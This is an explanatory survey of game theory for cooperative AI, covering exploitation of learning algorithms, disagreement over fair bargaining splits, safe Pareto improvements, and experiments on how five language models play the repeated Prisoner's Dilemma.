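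Suppose an algorithm defects at some point with probability d. This probability is the same against both opponents, because they behave identically until it defects. Its long-run average payoff is at most 3 − 2d against grim trigger and at most 3 + 2d against the cooperator, so it falls short of the best response by at least 2d and 2(1 − d), respectively. These two bounds add up to 2, so the larger expected shortfall is at least 1, and the algorithm can only get it that low by defecting with probability 1/2.

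An agent whose only goal is to cooperate can avoid the problem by never testing its opponent, since it then earns 3 against either one. The dilemma matters for algorithms designed to guarantee a best response, such as Manipulator.

Powers and Shoham suggest two ways around it. The first is to guarantee a best response only against opponents whose moves depend only on the agent's recent moves, or who sometimes try every move whatever has happened. Grim trigger fits neither description, because it keeps defecting in response to its own earlier defections. The second is to aim only for the highest average payoff the agent can still achieve after any opening sequence of moves. Against grim trigger that target is 1, so an algorithm can meet it even after a test that reduces its payoff from 3 to 1.

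Forgiving opponents can also be hard to identify. Suppose an opponent has started defecting and has only a 0.1% chance of returning to cooperation each time the agent cooperates. The agent would have to cooperate alone for about 1,000 rounds on average before it could tell this opponent from a constant defector.

### Failing to coordinate with a willing partner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that never tests misses only a chance to exploit someone. Loftin and Oliehoek show that the same problem can stop an agent from cooperating with a willing partner. In their example, Ann chooses left or right, and Bob chooses left, right or a safe option. Ann gets 2 if they choose the same direction, 0 if they choose different directions, and 1 if Bob chooses the safe option.

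Bob might follow either of two strategies. In one, he goes left as long as Ann does, but plays safe forever once she goes right. In the other, left and right are swapped. Ann could average 2 against either strategy if she knew which one he was using. Since she doesn't, her first move may end the chance of coordinating. Her best option is to pick a direction at random and stay with it, which averages 1.5.

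Few partners who want to cooperate would be this unforgiving, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners they call open-ended. If Ann commits to one move from now on, her long-run average with an open-ended partner depends only on that move, so early mistakes do no permanent harm.

A learning method called fictitious play is open-ended in games where both players want the same outcome. A player using it chooses the best response to how often the other player has made each move. If Bob uses it and Ann has gone left 1,000 times, he keeps going left until she has gone right more than 1,000 times, then switches to right. Earlier algorithms could guarantee good results only if the partner's reaction to a strategy became clear within a fixed or slowly growing number of rounds. Fictitious play violates that assumption because the longer the history, the longer Bob takes to react to a change.

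Loftin and Oliehoek proved that even forgiveness of this kind isn't enough. For any learning algorithm, they can construct an open-ended partner with whom it does worse in the long run than the best fixed move would have done. The proof uses a game in which Ann and Bob each choose one of N options, and Ann gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Her average falls short by at least about

½ × ((N − 2)/N)²,

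which is 0.32 with ten options and approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

In the proof, Bob knows Ann's algorithm and adapts his strategy to it. With ten options, there are three cases:

1. **Ann's algorithm eventually settles on one option.** Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. There must be some option that she settles on at most a tenth of the time. From then on, Bob chooses that option whenever she chose it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. Ann averages at most about 0.2, but would have averaged 1 by committing to the option Bob favours.
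2. **Her algorithm never stops switching.** Each time she switches, Bob predicts how long she will stay with the new option. He chooses at random for that long and would match her afterwards. She nearly always leaves too soon and averages about 0.1, although staying with any option would have earned her 1.
3. **Her algorithm might do either.** Bob uses whichever of these two strategies leaves her further below the best fixed move.

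Ann's loss here comes from poor coordination, and Bob doesn't profit from it. If they share the payoff, he loses as much as she does. Ann can still guarantee herself 0.1 per round, her security value, by choosing at random.

Bob's strategies are contrived, since a partner who could predict Ann so well could match her from the start. In the third case, it may be impossible to write a program that carries out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore leave open whether some learning program could succeed with every open-ended partner that is itself a program. The first two cases don't depend on that question, and they cover most learning algorithms in the literature.

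### Why low regret doesn't prevent exploitation

In the long run, an algorithm with low regret in the usual sense earns roughly its security value or more. Some single move would have earned at least that much against whatever mixture of moves the opponent played, and the algorithm does nearly as well as the best single move.

But this measure takes the opponent's moves as given. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that it captures little of how an opponent might choose those moves strategically. In Chicken, an opponent who never yields can therefore exploit a learner that has no regret, because the learner's best single move against that opponent is to yield.

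*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves a general version of this result. An opponent's Stackelberg payoff is the most it could earn by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other player respond as well as possible. Under mild conditions, an opponent can earn almost this much per round against any learner whose average regret approaches zero.

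An opponent who knows the algorithm can sometimes earn more by changing their play over time. Many standard algorithms nearly always choose a move that would have earned close to the highest total so far. The game below slightly simplifies an example by Deng and colleagues. Bob chooses the row and Ann, the learner, chooses the column. Bob's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
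| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Bob wants Ann to choose Right while he plays Bottom, but he can't achieve this by committing to a fixed strategy. If he plays Bottom more than half the time, Ann does best to choose Middle, and he loses 2 per round. If he plays Bottom half the time or less, his gains when she chooses Right can't exceed his losses. His Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

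Suppose instead that he plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the total each of Ann's moves would have earned by the end of each stage.

| Rounds | Bob plays | Left | Middle | Right | Ann chooses | Bob gets per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 2 |

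Bob's play in the first 500 rounds gives Middle such a poor record that Ann doesn't consider it until the end of the game. He averages 0.9 per round. Ann gains 50 points, loses 50 and then earns nothing, for a total of 0. No single move played every round would have earned her more, so her regret is zero.

A stronger measure, swap regret, detects the problem. For each move, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing that move with another every time. Ann chose Right in 450 rounds, all while Bob played Bottom, and Middle would have earned her 1 point each time. Her swap regret is therefore 450.

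Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff against an algorithm that keeps its average swap regret near zero. The same limit holds for ordinary regret if the learner has only two moves or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. But the limit doesn't prevent bullying in Chicken, where a bully who always insists gets 1, the Stackelberg payoff.

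Low swap regret may therefore be a poor choice for the learner too. Brown and colleagues studied games in which no pair of fixed moves is a Nash equilibrium. In almost all of them, if both players use algorithms with low swap regret, at least one would gain by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead. An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to experiment to find its best commitment, and low swap regret can make the learner easier to exploit by shortening that search. In one family of games, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of available moves if the learner has only low ordinary regret, because each experiment must outweigh the learner's whole history. It grows much more slowly if the learner has low swap regret.

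Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for steering a learner can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of moves. Their result covers a broad class of standard learning algorithms, but it gives those learners little protection, because an opponent who knows the payoffs can efficiently compute its Stackelberg strategy.

Facing several learners can weaken an exploiter's position. In an example from D'Andrea (2022), *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, two learners must coordinate with each other on one of two outcomes. A third player gets 1 from the first outcome and 0 from the second. The learners can settle on the second without any regret, which leaves the third player with 0 instead of its Stackelberg payoff of 1.

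### Counting how the opponent would have reacted

Liu and colleagues use the name repeated policy regret for their alternative measure, which lets the other players react to the comparison strategy. If players can remember everything, this is essentially the standard that Loftin and Oliehoek proved no algorithm can always meet. Liu and colleagues therefore asked what restrictions would make low regret possible, and proved that three are necessary:

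- **The comparison strategy must change slowly.** Suppose a player guesses which side of a coin an opponent will show, and the opponent always shows the side that the player is less likely to guess. The player is wrong at least half the time, while a comparison strategy that could change freely would be right in every round.
- **The comparison strategy must have an imperfect memory.** Otherwise it could count the rounds and follow a fixed list of correct guesses.
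- **The opponent must have an imperfect memory.** Otherwise one early move could have permanent consequences, as with grim trigger.

The example for the third restriction is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4. The opponent opens with one of two signals. After the first signal, it copies the player's opening move forever, and after the second, it does the opposite forever. The player must make its opening move before it sees the signal. An opponent that knows the player's algorithm can choose the signal that makes its own permanent defection at least as likely as permanent cooperation. The player then averages at most 2.5, but the right opening move would have earned it at least 3.

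Liu and colleagues formalize the memory restriction by requiring the influence of past rounds to fade exponentially. Under this requirement, a player also cannot rule out a move after some histories but not others. This excludes grim trigger, but also strict tit-for-tat, whose chance of cooperating drops from 1 to 0 after one defection.

One of their algorithms works under a looser condition that allows reciprocity with occasional errors. Players may react to a fixed number of recent rounds, as long as every move always has at least a small probability. Generous tit-for-tat with 1% random errors meets this condition. The opponent must also change its strategy slowly. If the total change in the opponent's strategy stays the same, halving the guaranteed limit on regret per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds.

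If all players keep their repeated policy regret low and consider only slowly changing alternatives, the strategies they used, repeated in a cycle, form an approximate perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low ordinary regret leads both players to defect, whereas low repeated policy regret also allows nearly full cooperation between two forgiving players. It doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is also one of these equilibria.

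Liu and colleagues found the better outcomes in the Stag Hunt using a simpler version of the measure, which considers changing only one round's strategy at a time. Cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single Stag Hunt, so the players didn't need to discover reciprocity as they would in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Guarantees for a defined class of partners

These results rule out an algorithm that plays the best response to every opponent, but an algorithm can still do nearly as well as possible with a stated class of opponents and keep its payoff floor against all others. Manipulator guarantees both, because it can protect its floor without an accurate model of its opponent.

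It is hard to define a class of partners that includes realistic ones. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners who have a reason to adapt. If Bob is sure that Ann will go left, he earns as much by always going left as by threatening to play safe. Always going left is simpler, so he would make no threat if he prefers simple strategies. But if he thought she was equally likely to go either way, he would have good reason to respond to her moves. They left the design of algorithms for such partners to later work.

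Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, instead consider a newcomer to a population whose members already cooperate with each other. They make two assumptions:

1. **Consistency.** Each member has low ordinary regret with any partner.
2. **Compatibility.** Any two members each earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the single game that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

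These assumptions aren't enough for a newcomer who knows nothing else about the population. Members might begin with a secret handshake, a sequence of moves they use to tell each other what they want, and then play an agreed equilibrium. If a newcomer gets the handshake wrong, the members switch to a cautious learning algorithm. The newcomer therefore needs records of members playing with each other.

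Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, explain why compatibility and consistency are both needed. Without compatibility, the members might always settle on poor outcomes, and the newcomer could not learn how to do better from any amount of data. Without consistency, they might punish a single wrong move for the rest of the game. The newcomer would then have to imitate them perfectly, and the number of recorded games this takes grows exponentially with the length of the game.

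With both assumptions, the newcomer can imitate a member for a short time and then commit to a strategy whose best response gives the partner nearly as much as it was already earning. Because the partner has low regret, it will learn to respond well. A bully can exploit this predictability, but the newcomer uses it to keep the partner in a good arrangement.

Imitating for only a short time requires much less data. With two possible moves, each additional round of imitation quadruples the main factor in Çelikok and colleagues' bound. That factor is 4,096 for five rounds and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for 100 rounds.

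The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, not the newcomer's. Çelikok and colleagues expect that in practice an outcome that is good for one will usually be good for the other. But an impostor could exploit a newcomer who commits to a fixed strategy. The newcomer could limit this risk by switching to its maximin strategy if its average payoff fell too low, as Manipulator does.

The consistency assumption also rules out reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players with low ordinary regret nearly always defect. A population that meets both assumptions can therefore teach a newcomer how to coordinate in a game like the Stag Hunt, but not how to reciprocate.

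## Bargaining: when agents disagree about the fair split

A newcomer who imitates a population joins an existing arrangement, but two agents who have no arrangement yet may both want to cooperate and still disagree about how. This difficulty is easy to miss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 3 points each is the obvious goal. A bargaining problem has several efficient outcomes (ones where neither player could get more without the other getting less), and the players rank them differently.

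Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use this small example:

| | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player is tempted to betray the other, since both get nothing if their choices differ. Ann can guarantee herself an average of 4/3 by choosing B a third of the time, and Bob can guarantee himself 2/3 by choosing B two thirds of the time. Both efficient outcomes give each player more than that, so they disagree only about the surplus above these guaranteed amounts.

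### Four fair answers to one question

Ann and Bob could settle the matter with a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for everyone. But different reasonable rules lead to different results. The table shows the result under each of four rules if the players can alternate between the two efficient outcomes. LAFF, the learning algorithm that doesn't reward bullying, uses the third rule.

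| Rule | What it maximizes | Share of rounds at (4, 1) | Ann averages | Bob averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the payoffs | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Nash | Product of the payoffs | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| LAFF's rule | Smaller gain over the security value | 22% | 2.44 | 1.78 |
| Egalitarian | Smaller payoff | 0% | 2 | 2 |

All four are impartial, meaning that they would give the same result if the players swapped places. Impartiality does exclude some demands. If the efficient outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select the second, and Bob couldn't defend it as fair.

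Part of the disagreement is about units. Halving Ann's payoffs would not change her preferences, but it would make the outcomes (2, 1) and (1, 2). The game would then be symmetric, and every impartial rule would select a coin toss. The Nash rule selects the coin toss in both versions because such changes of scale don't affect it, but it has a different flaw, which is that improving the available outcomes can leave one player worse off. None of the rules that Stastny and colleagues compare has all five properties they list as desirable.

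### What happens when separately trained agents meet

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two social dilemmas and two bargaining problems. The social dilemmas were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can take coins that belong to each other. The bargaining problems were the game above, played repeatedly, and a version of the Coin Game in which sharing the coins efficiently benefits one player more than the other. Some agents used LOLA, the early opponent-shaping method. Others used a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that can pursue any chosen welfare function.

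In the social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated as well as agents that had trained together. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but its separate runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so its agents clashed too.

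In the modified Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents from 0 (no cooperation) to 1 (the best result under one of the welfare functions). Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82. A utilitarian agent and one that disliked inequality scored 0.12, but 0.92 when they swapped positions, so a difference in principle doesn't always cause a clash. When it did cause one, the tit-for-tat agents made matters worse by punishing some moves as defections even though they were fair by their partner's principle.

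Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one standard of fairness. Such an agent keeps a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different one, it picks again at random from its list. It punishes only moves that fit none of the functions on its list. In the repeated version of the small game, two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

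The drawback of this flexibility is that a less flexible agent can determine which rule is used. If Ann's agent accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule and Bob's accepts only the egalitarian one, they always end up at (2, 2). The table shows each player's payoff for each pairing of agents.

| | Bob's agent accepts both rules | Bob's agent accepts only his favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent accepts both rules** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
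| **Ann's agent accepts only her favourite** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which sending a stubborn agent amounts to insisting.

### Whether this trade-off is fundamental

Stastny and colleagues argue that the trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation is fundamental. Suppose Ann's agent aims for (4, 1) and never lets Bob average more than 1, so he gains nothing by demanding more. Bob's agent aims for (2, 2) and never lets Ann average more than 2. Together, these limits hold the players to at most (2, 1). To reach anything more efficient, at least one agent would have to relax its limit, and its opponent would then profit from holding out.

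The argument is sound, and better communication wouldn't solve the problem. It follows directly from requiring that exploitation go unrewarded when the two sides measure it by different standards. But the argument proves less than the experiments might suggest, because it limits the players' payoffs to (2, 1), not to zero. They could reach (2, 1) by playing each efficient outcome in a third of the rounds and deliberately failing to match in the rest. Agents that permanently punish any departure do much worse, but permanent punishment is a design choice.

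The loss also depends on how far apart the standards are. If Ann's agent aimed for the coin toss, which gives her 3 and Bob 1.5, the limit would be (2, 1.5), and they would waste only a sixth of the rounds.

A greedy standard of fairness can even leave an agent below its payoff floor. Suppose Bob always chooses S. To hold his average payoff to 1, Ann can match him in only half the rounds, so she also averages 1, below her floor of 4/3. If she considers 1.5 fair for him, she can match him in three quarters of the rounds and average 1.5 herself.

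People who deploy learning agents can avoid this disagreement by agreeing on a welfare function beforehand, even if they don't know what environment the agents will face (Clifton and Riché, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Agreement may also be easier before anyone knows which welfare function will favour them.

### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

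An agent can accept some unfair deals without encouraging them. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting such a deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one.

In his example, two players can get 12 points each by cooperating fully over four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, or 8 each by always defecting. Ann considers 12 each fair, but Bob sincerely believes that he should get 13 and she should get 11. If she accepted his version, other people would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. She can instead accept a deal that gives her 10 and Bob 11, which is better for both than 8 each but worse for Bob than 12 each. Each side can prepare a series of such fallback deals, each worse for the other side than the last, until they find one that both accept.

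*Cooperative Oracles* later formalized the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other considers fair for it. Ann would get 11 and Bob 12. In the game with outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2), this rule gives exactly (2, 1), the limit derived above. But Bob gets 12 whatever he claims, so exaggerating lowers only Ann's payoff, not his own. Yudkowsky replied that if exaggerating carries no penalty, even a few partners who give in make it worthwhile to claim more. A small penalty for each step away from fairness removes that incentive.

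A later version of the proposal uses chance to impose the penalty. Suppose Bob proposes a division of 10 points, and Ann can only accept it or leave both with nothing. She considers 5 each fair, but he demands 6. If she accepts with probability p, he averages 6p, which is less than the 5 he would get from an even split as long as p is below 5/6. At p = 0.82, for example, Bob averages 4.92 and Ann 3.28, so together they lose 1.8 points on average.

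The table gives the limiting values for larger demands. Ann should accept slightly less often than shown, which keeps Bob just under 5.

| Bob demands | Ann accepts | Bob averages | Ann averages | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Ann keeps her payoff floor of zero and doesn't reward exploitation, but she gives up parity, since Bob still averages more than she does.

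A reply to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about this strategy, objects that the strategy can't get a better offer from a rational opponent than flatly refusing anything below 5, and that it might even encourage an over-optimistic opponent to gamble on a low offer. The first point is correct, because both policies make 5 Bob's best demand. They differ only if he demands more anyway, perhaps because he sees fairness differently. Ann then gets nothing if she flatly refuses, but 3.33 on average if she follows the random rule.

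The rule works only if Bob believes that Ann will really refuse one time in six, even though she would rather have 4 points than none once he has made the offer. He also mustn't be able to try again. If he can repeat a refused offer once, she ends up accepting 97% of the time, and he averages 5.83 points. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about opponents who can make the same offer to someone else.

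The rule also can't prevent large losses when agents have very different standards of fairness. If Ann and Bob each believe they deserve 8 of the 10 points, she should accept his demand for 8 at most a quarter of the time. At that maximum rate, he averages 2 points, she averages 0.5, and together they lose three quarters of the total.

### The race to commit first

If Bob could read Ann's code, he could verify how often she refuses, but the players still wouldn't know which split to choose. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player picks the equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, the combined result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. The problem arises in program games as well as repeated ones.

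*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how two programs can fail to agree even though each can read the other's code. Ann and Bob want to schedule a meeting. The first slot gives Ann 3 and Bob 1, the second gives Ann 1 and Bob 3, the third gives each of them 1, and they get nothing if they don't meet. Ann suspects that Bob's program will choose the second slot unless hers always chooses the first, in which case it will accept the first. Her best choice is therefore a program that always chooses the first slot. Bob suspects the same of her program, with the slots reversed, and submits one that always chooses the second, so they don't meet.

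Readable code can also make the conflict worse, because a commitment is more useful as a threat when the other side can verify it. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who choose actions purely for their consequences and therefore want to commit as early as possible. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. By committing early, they also commit before they understand the situation.

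Suppose two agents are dividing 10 points. Each can commit to demanding 6 before it learns whether the other has committed. Two uncommitted agents get 5 each, an uncommitted agent accepts what a committed one leaves, and two committed agents get nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 20% of the time, both get nothing 4% of the time, and each averages 4.8 points. If the demand is 9, each commits 80% of the time, both get nothing 64% of the time, and each averages 1.8 points.

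An agent can discourage this by refusing to reward early commitment. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) compares a committed opponent to a boulder in the road. An agent should swerve around a natural boulder, but not around an opponent who committed because it expected the agent to swerve. If uncommitted agents gave in slightly less than five-sixths of the time to a demand for 6, committing would earn less than 5 on average, so nobody would gain from it.

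This works only if the other side knows the policy before it commits. If an opponent commits to its demand because it wrongly expects the agent to give in, it can't back down, and both sides lose. It may also be hard to tell the two kinds of boulder apart, for example when an opponent sends a representative who has no authority to negotiate.

### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

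Another approach leaves the dispute over the split alone and reduces the damage when negotiations fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints an expert representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. By default, both countries also send their armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. The payoffs are then:

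| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries can improve the result even without knowing what their representatives will do. They tell both representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting demands as if each country got −3. The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But without armies, conflicting demands don't lead to a war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

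Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves every player at least as well off however the representatives play. This holds as long as the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and play games with the same structure in the same way. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time. Under the original instructions, war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

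Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. The instructions must also be visible and binding. If one country secretly told its representative that a clash was harmless, that representative would always demand the desert.

Players may also disagree about which of these improvements to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other. Each program has a default demand. If the two demands conflict, each program lists fallback outcomes it would accept, and the programs switch to an outcome on both lists if there is one.

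In the game with outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2), suppose the default demands conflict and leave both players with nothing. Ann can safely list every outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and her at least 2. Bob gets no more from these than he would by accepting her demand, so he has no reason to hold out for them. He can likewise list every outcome that gives Ann exactly 2 and him at least 1, and only (2, 1) is on both lists.

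In general, this method guarantees each player the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome. Here, that is the most that two agents with opposed standards can get without rewarding each other's demands, so renegotiation can recover everything that Stastny and colleagues' argument allows. The guarantee holds only if each player is sure that the other won't respond to a longer list of fallbacks by becoming tougher. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that no better payoff is guaranteed, because players can always hold beliefs that keep them from improving on this one.

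Payments make safe improvements possible in more games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which Ann and Bob play a version of Chicken where Bob can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and him nothing. Bob would never choose to concede, but the two can agree to each write down "dare" or "swerve" and let the notes determine their real moves and a payment.

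| What they write | Payoffs if they simply did this | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ann dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ann swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if Ann writes "dare" and Bob writes "swerve", he concedes and she gives him 3 of her 8 points. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. Preserving those incentives requires keeping some of the danger, so when both write "dare", they still crash in 5 cases out of 12.

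Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements more common and larger in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell outsiders a contract whose value depends on what they write, such improvements exist in almost every game where the players' payoffs don't add up to a constant. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), studies improvements that rely only on promises others can check afterwards.

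### When each side knows only its own needs

All the methods so far assume that Ann and Bob know each other's payoffs. In practice, a buyer knows how much it values a product, but the seller can only guess. An agent that adjusts its demands to the other side's needs then has to rely on what the other side says those needs are.

Suppose a product costs Ann $20 to make and is worth $80 to Bob. If they split the gain equally, he pays $50. But if he says it is worth only $60 to him and she believes him, he pays $40. The more Ann's agent accommodates claimed needs, the more it rewards false claims. She could insist on a fixed price of $50, which leaves Bob no reason to lie. But she would lose a sale to a buyer who really values the product at $45, even though both could have gained.

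Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no method of bargaining can avoid this conflict entirely. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item, and it makes these assumptions:

- Each side knows its own value for the item but not the other's. The values are statistically independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range, with no gaps.
- The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade would be worthwhile.
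- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Both take part voluntarily, so neither expects to lose by bargaining, whatever its value.
- No outsider subsidizes the trade.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the buyer and seller always trade when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem covers every possible sequence of offers, messages and payments.

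An example shows why. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be $16.67, counting cases where there was nothing to gain. A buyer who values the item at $61 could pretend to value it at $60. It would trade as often and pay as much as a real $60 buyer, but gain $1 more from each trade. To have no reason to lie, a $61 buyer must therefore earn more on average than a $60 buyer, by at least $1 times the 60% chance of a trade. Adding up these steps from $0 shows that an honest buyer must earn $16.67 on average, and the same reasoning applies to the seller. Together, they would have to earn $33.33 on average, twice what the trades produce.

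The loss can be modest. In this example, the best possible procedure yields an average gain of $14.06, or 84% of the maximum, and a fixed price of $50 yields $12.50, or 75%. One way to reach 84% is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, both misstate their values, and they trade only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. A buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33 and a seller who values it at $40 asks for $51.67, so they don't trade and lose a gain of $20.

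This result depends on its assumptions. If the buyer's value were always above $60 and the seller's always below $40, a fixed price of $50 would produce every worthwhile trade, and neither side would have to reveal anything. In the original example, an outsider could also make every worthwhile trade possible by covering the shortfall, which averages $16.67.

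## How language-model agents behave

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly negotiate and trade on people's behalf. Unlike tit-for-tat or LAFF, they follow no written rule that anyone can check for a payoff floor, so researchers infer their strategies from experiments. The more useful experiments record how a model responds to betrayal as well as how often it cooperates, because a model that cooperates with everyone, including cheats, also has a high cooperation rate.

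### The strategies of five models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (January 2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Their prompt called the two moves L and R, and mentioned neither cooperation nor the name of the game. They asked each model for its opening move 50 times, and for its next move 50 times after each possible result of the previous round.

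The answers give a complete strategy with one round of memory. The table shows how often each model cooperated in each situation, with the model's own move listed first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
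| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

Four of the models always retaliated after a betrayal, and Llama did so about three times in four. The models differed more in how readily they returned to cooperation. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, defected only in the round right after a betrayal, while GPT-4o never cooperated again once anyone had defected.

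These probabilities also determine how each strategy would do against an opponent it never played. The next table gives the long-run averages against an opponent that always defects, along with Pal and colleagues' classification of each strategy.

| Model | Model gets | Defector gets | Partner if the game never ends | Partner if each round has a 1% chance of being the last | Rival if the game never ends |
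|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | 3.00 | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 2.18 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 3.00 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 2.72 | Yes | Yes | No |

All five agents cooperate fully with copies of themselves in the endless game, and no opponent gains by exploiting them. But only GPT-4o keeps its payoff floor. Claude and GPT-5 barely qualify as partners, because a constant defector earns as much against them as a cooperator does. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, early rounds count for slightly more, so the defector averages 3.01 and they no longer qualify. Gemini also loses its partner status then, because it sometimes opens with a defection and two copies average only 2.96.

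GPT-4o's strategy protects it from exploitation but recovers poorly from mistakes. After one accidental defection, two copies of it would keep defecting until both cooperated by accident in the same round. Two copies of Claude's strategy would take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do, but any second mistake would restore cooperation. They would average about 2.75 points per round when mistakes are rare. Two copies of GPT-5's strategy would recover in about three rounds, because a copy sometimes defects twice in a row. This leads to mutual defection, after which both copies cooperate.

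Pal and colleagues also entered the five strategies in 15 small tournaments, each based on a different version of the experiment. Claude's strategy won 12 of them. None of the entrants always defected, so the strategy's weakness against defectors did not lower its scores.

### Longer memory, short games and known endings

How easily the models could be exploited depended on the situation. When Pal and colleagues showed them the last two rounds instead of one, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced partner strategies, but Gemini and Llama didn't. Llama usually overlooked a single betrayal and retaliated only after two in a row, like tit-for-two-tats. An opponent that defected every second round would average about 3.7 against that strategy, compared with Llama's 1.7.

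The experimenters also told the models how likely the game was to end after each round. Llama then switched to grim trigger, which remains a partner strategy even when that chance is 50%. Claude kept using Forgiver whatever the chance. At 50%, an agent that always defects would average 3.67 against Forgiver.

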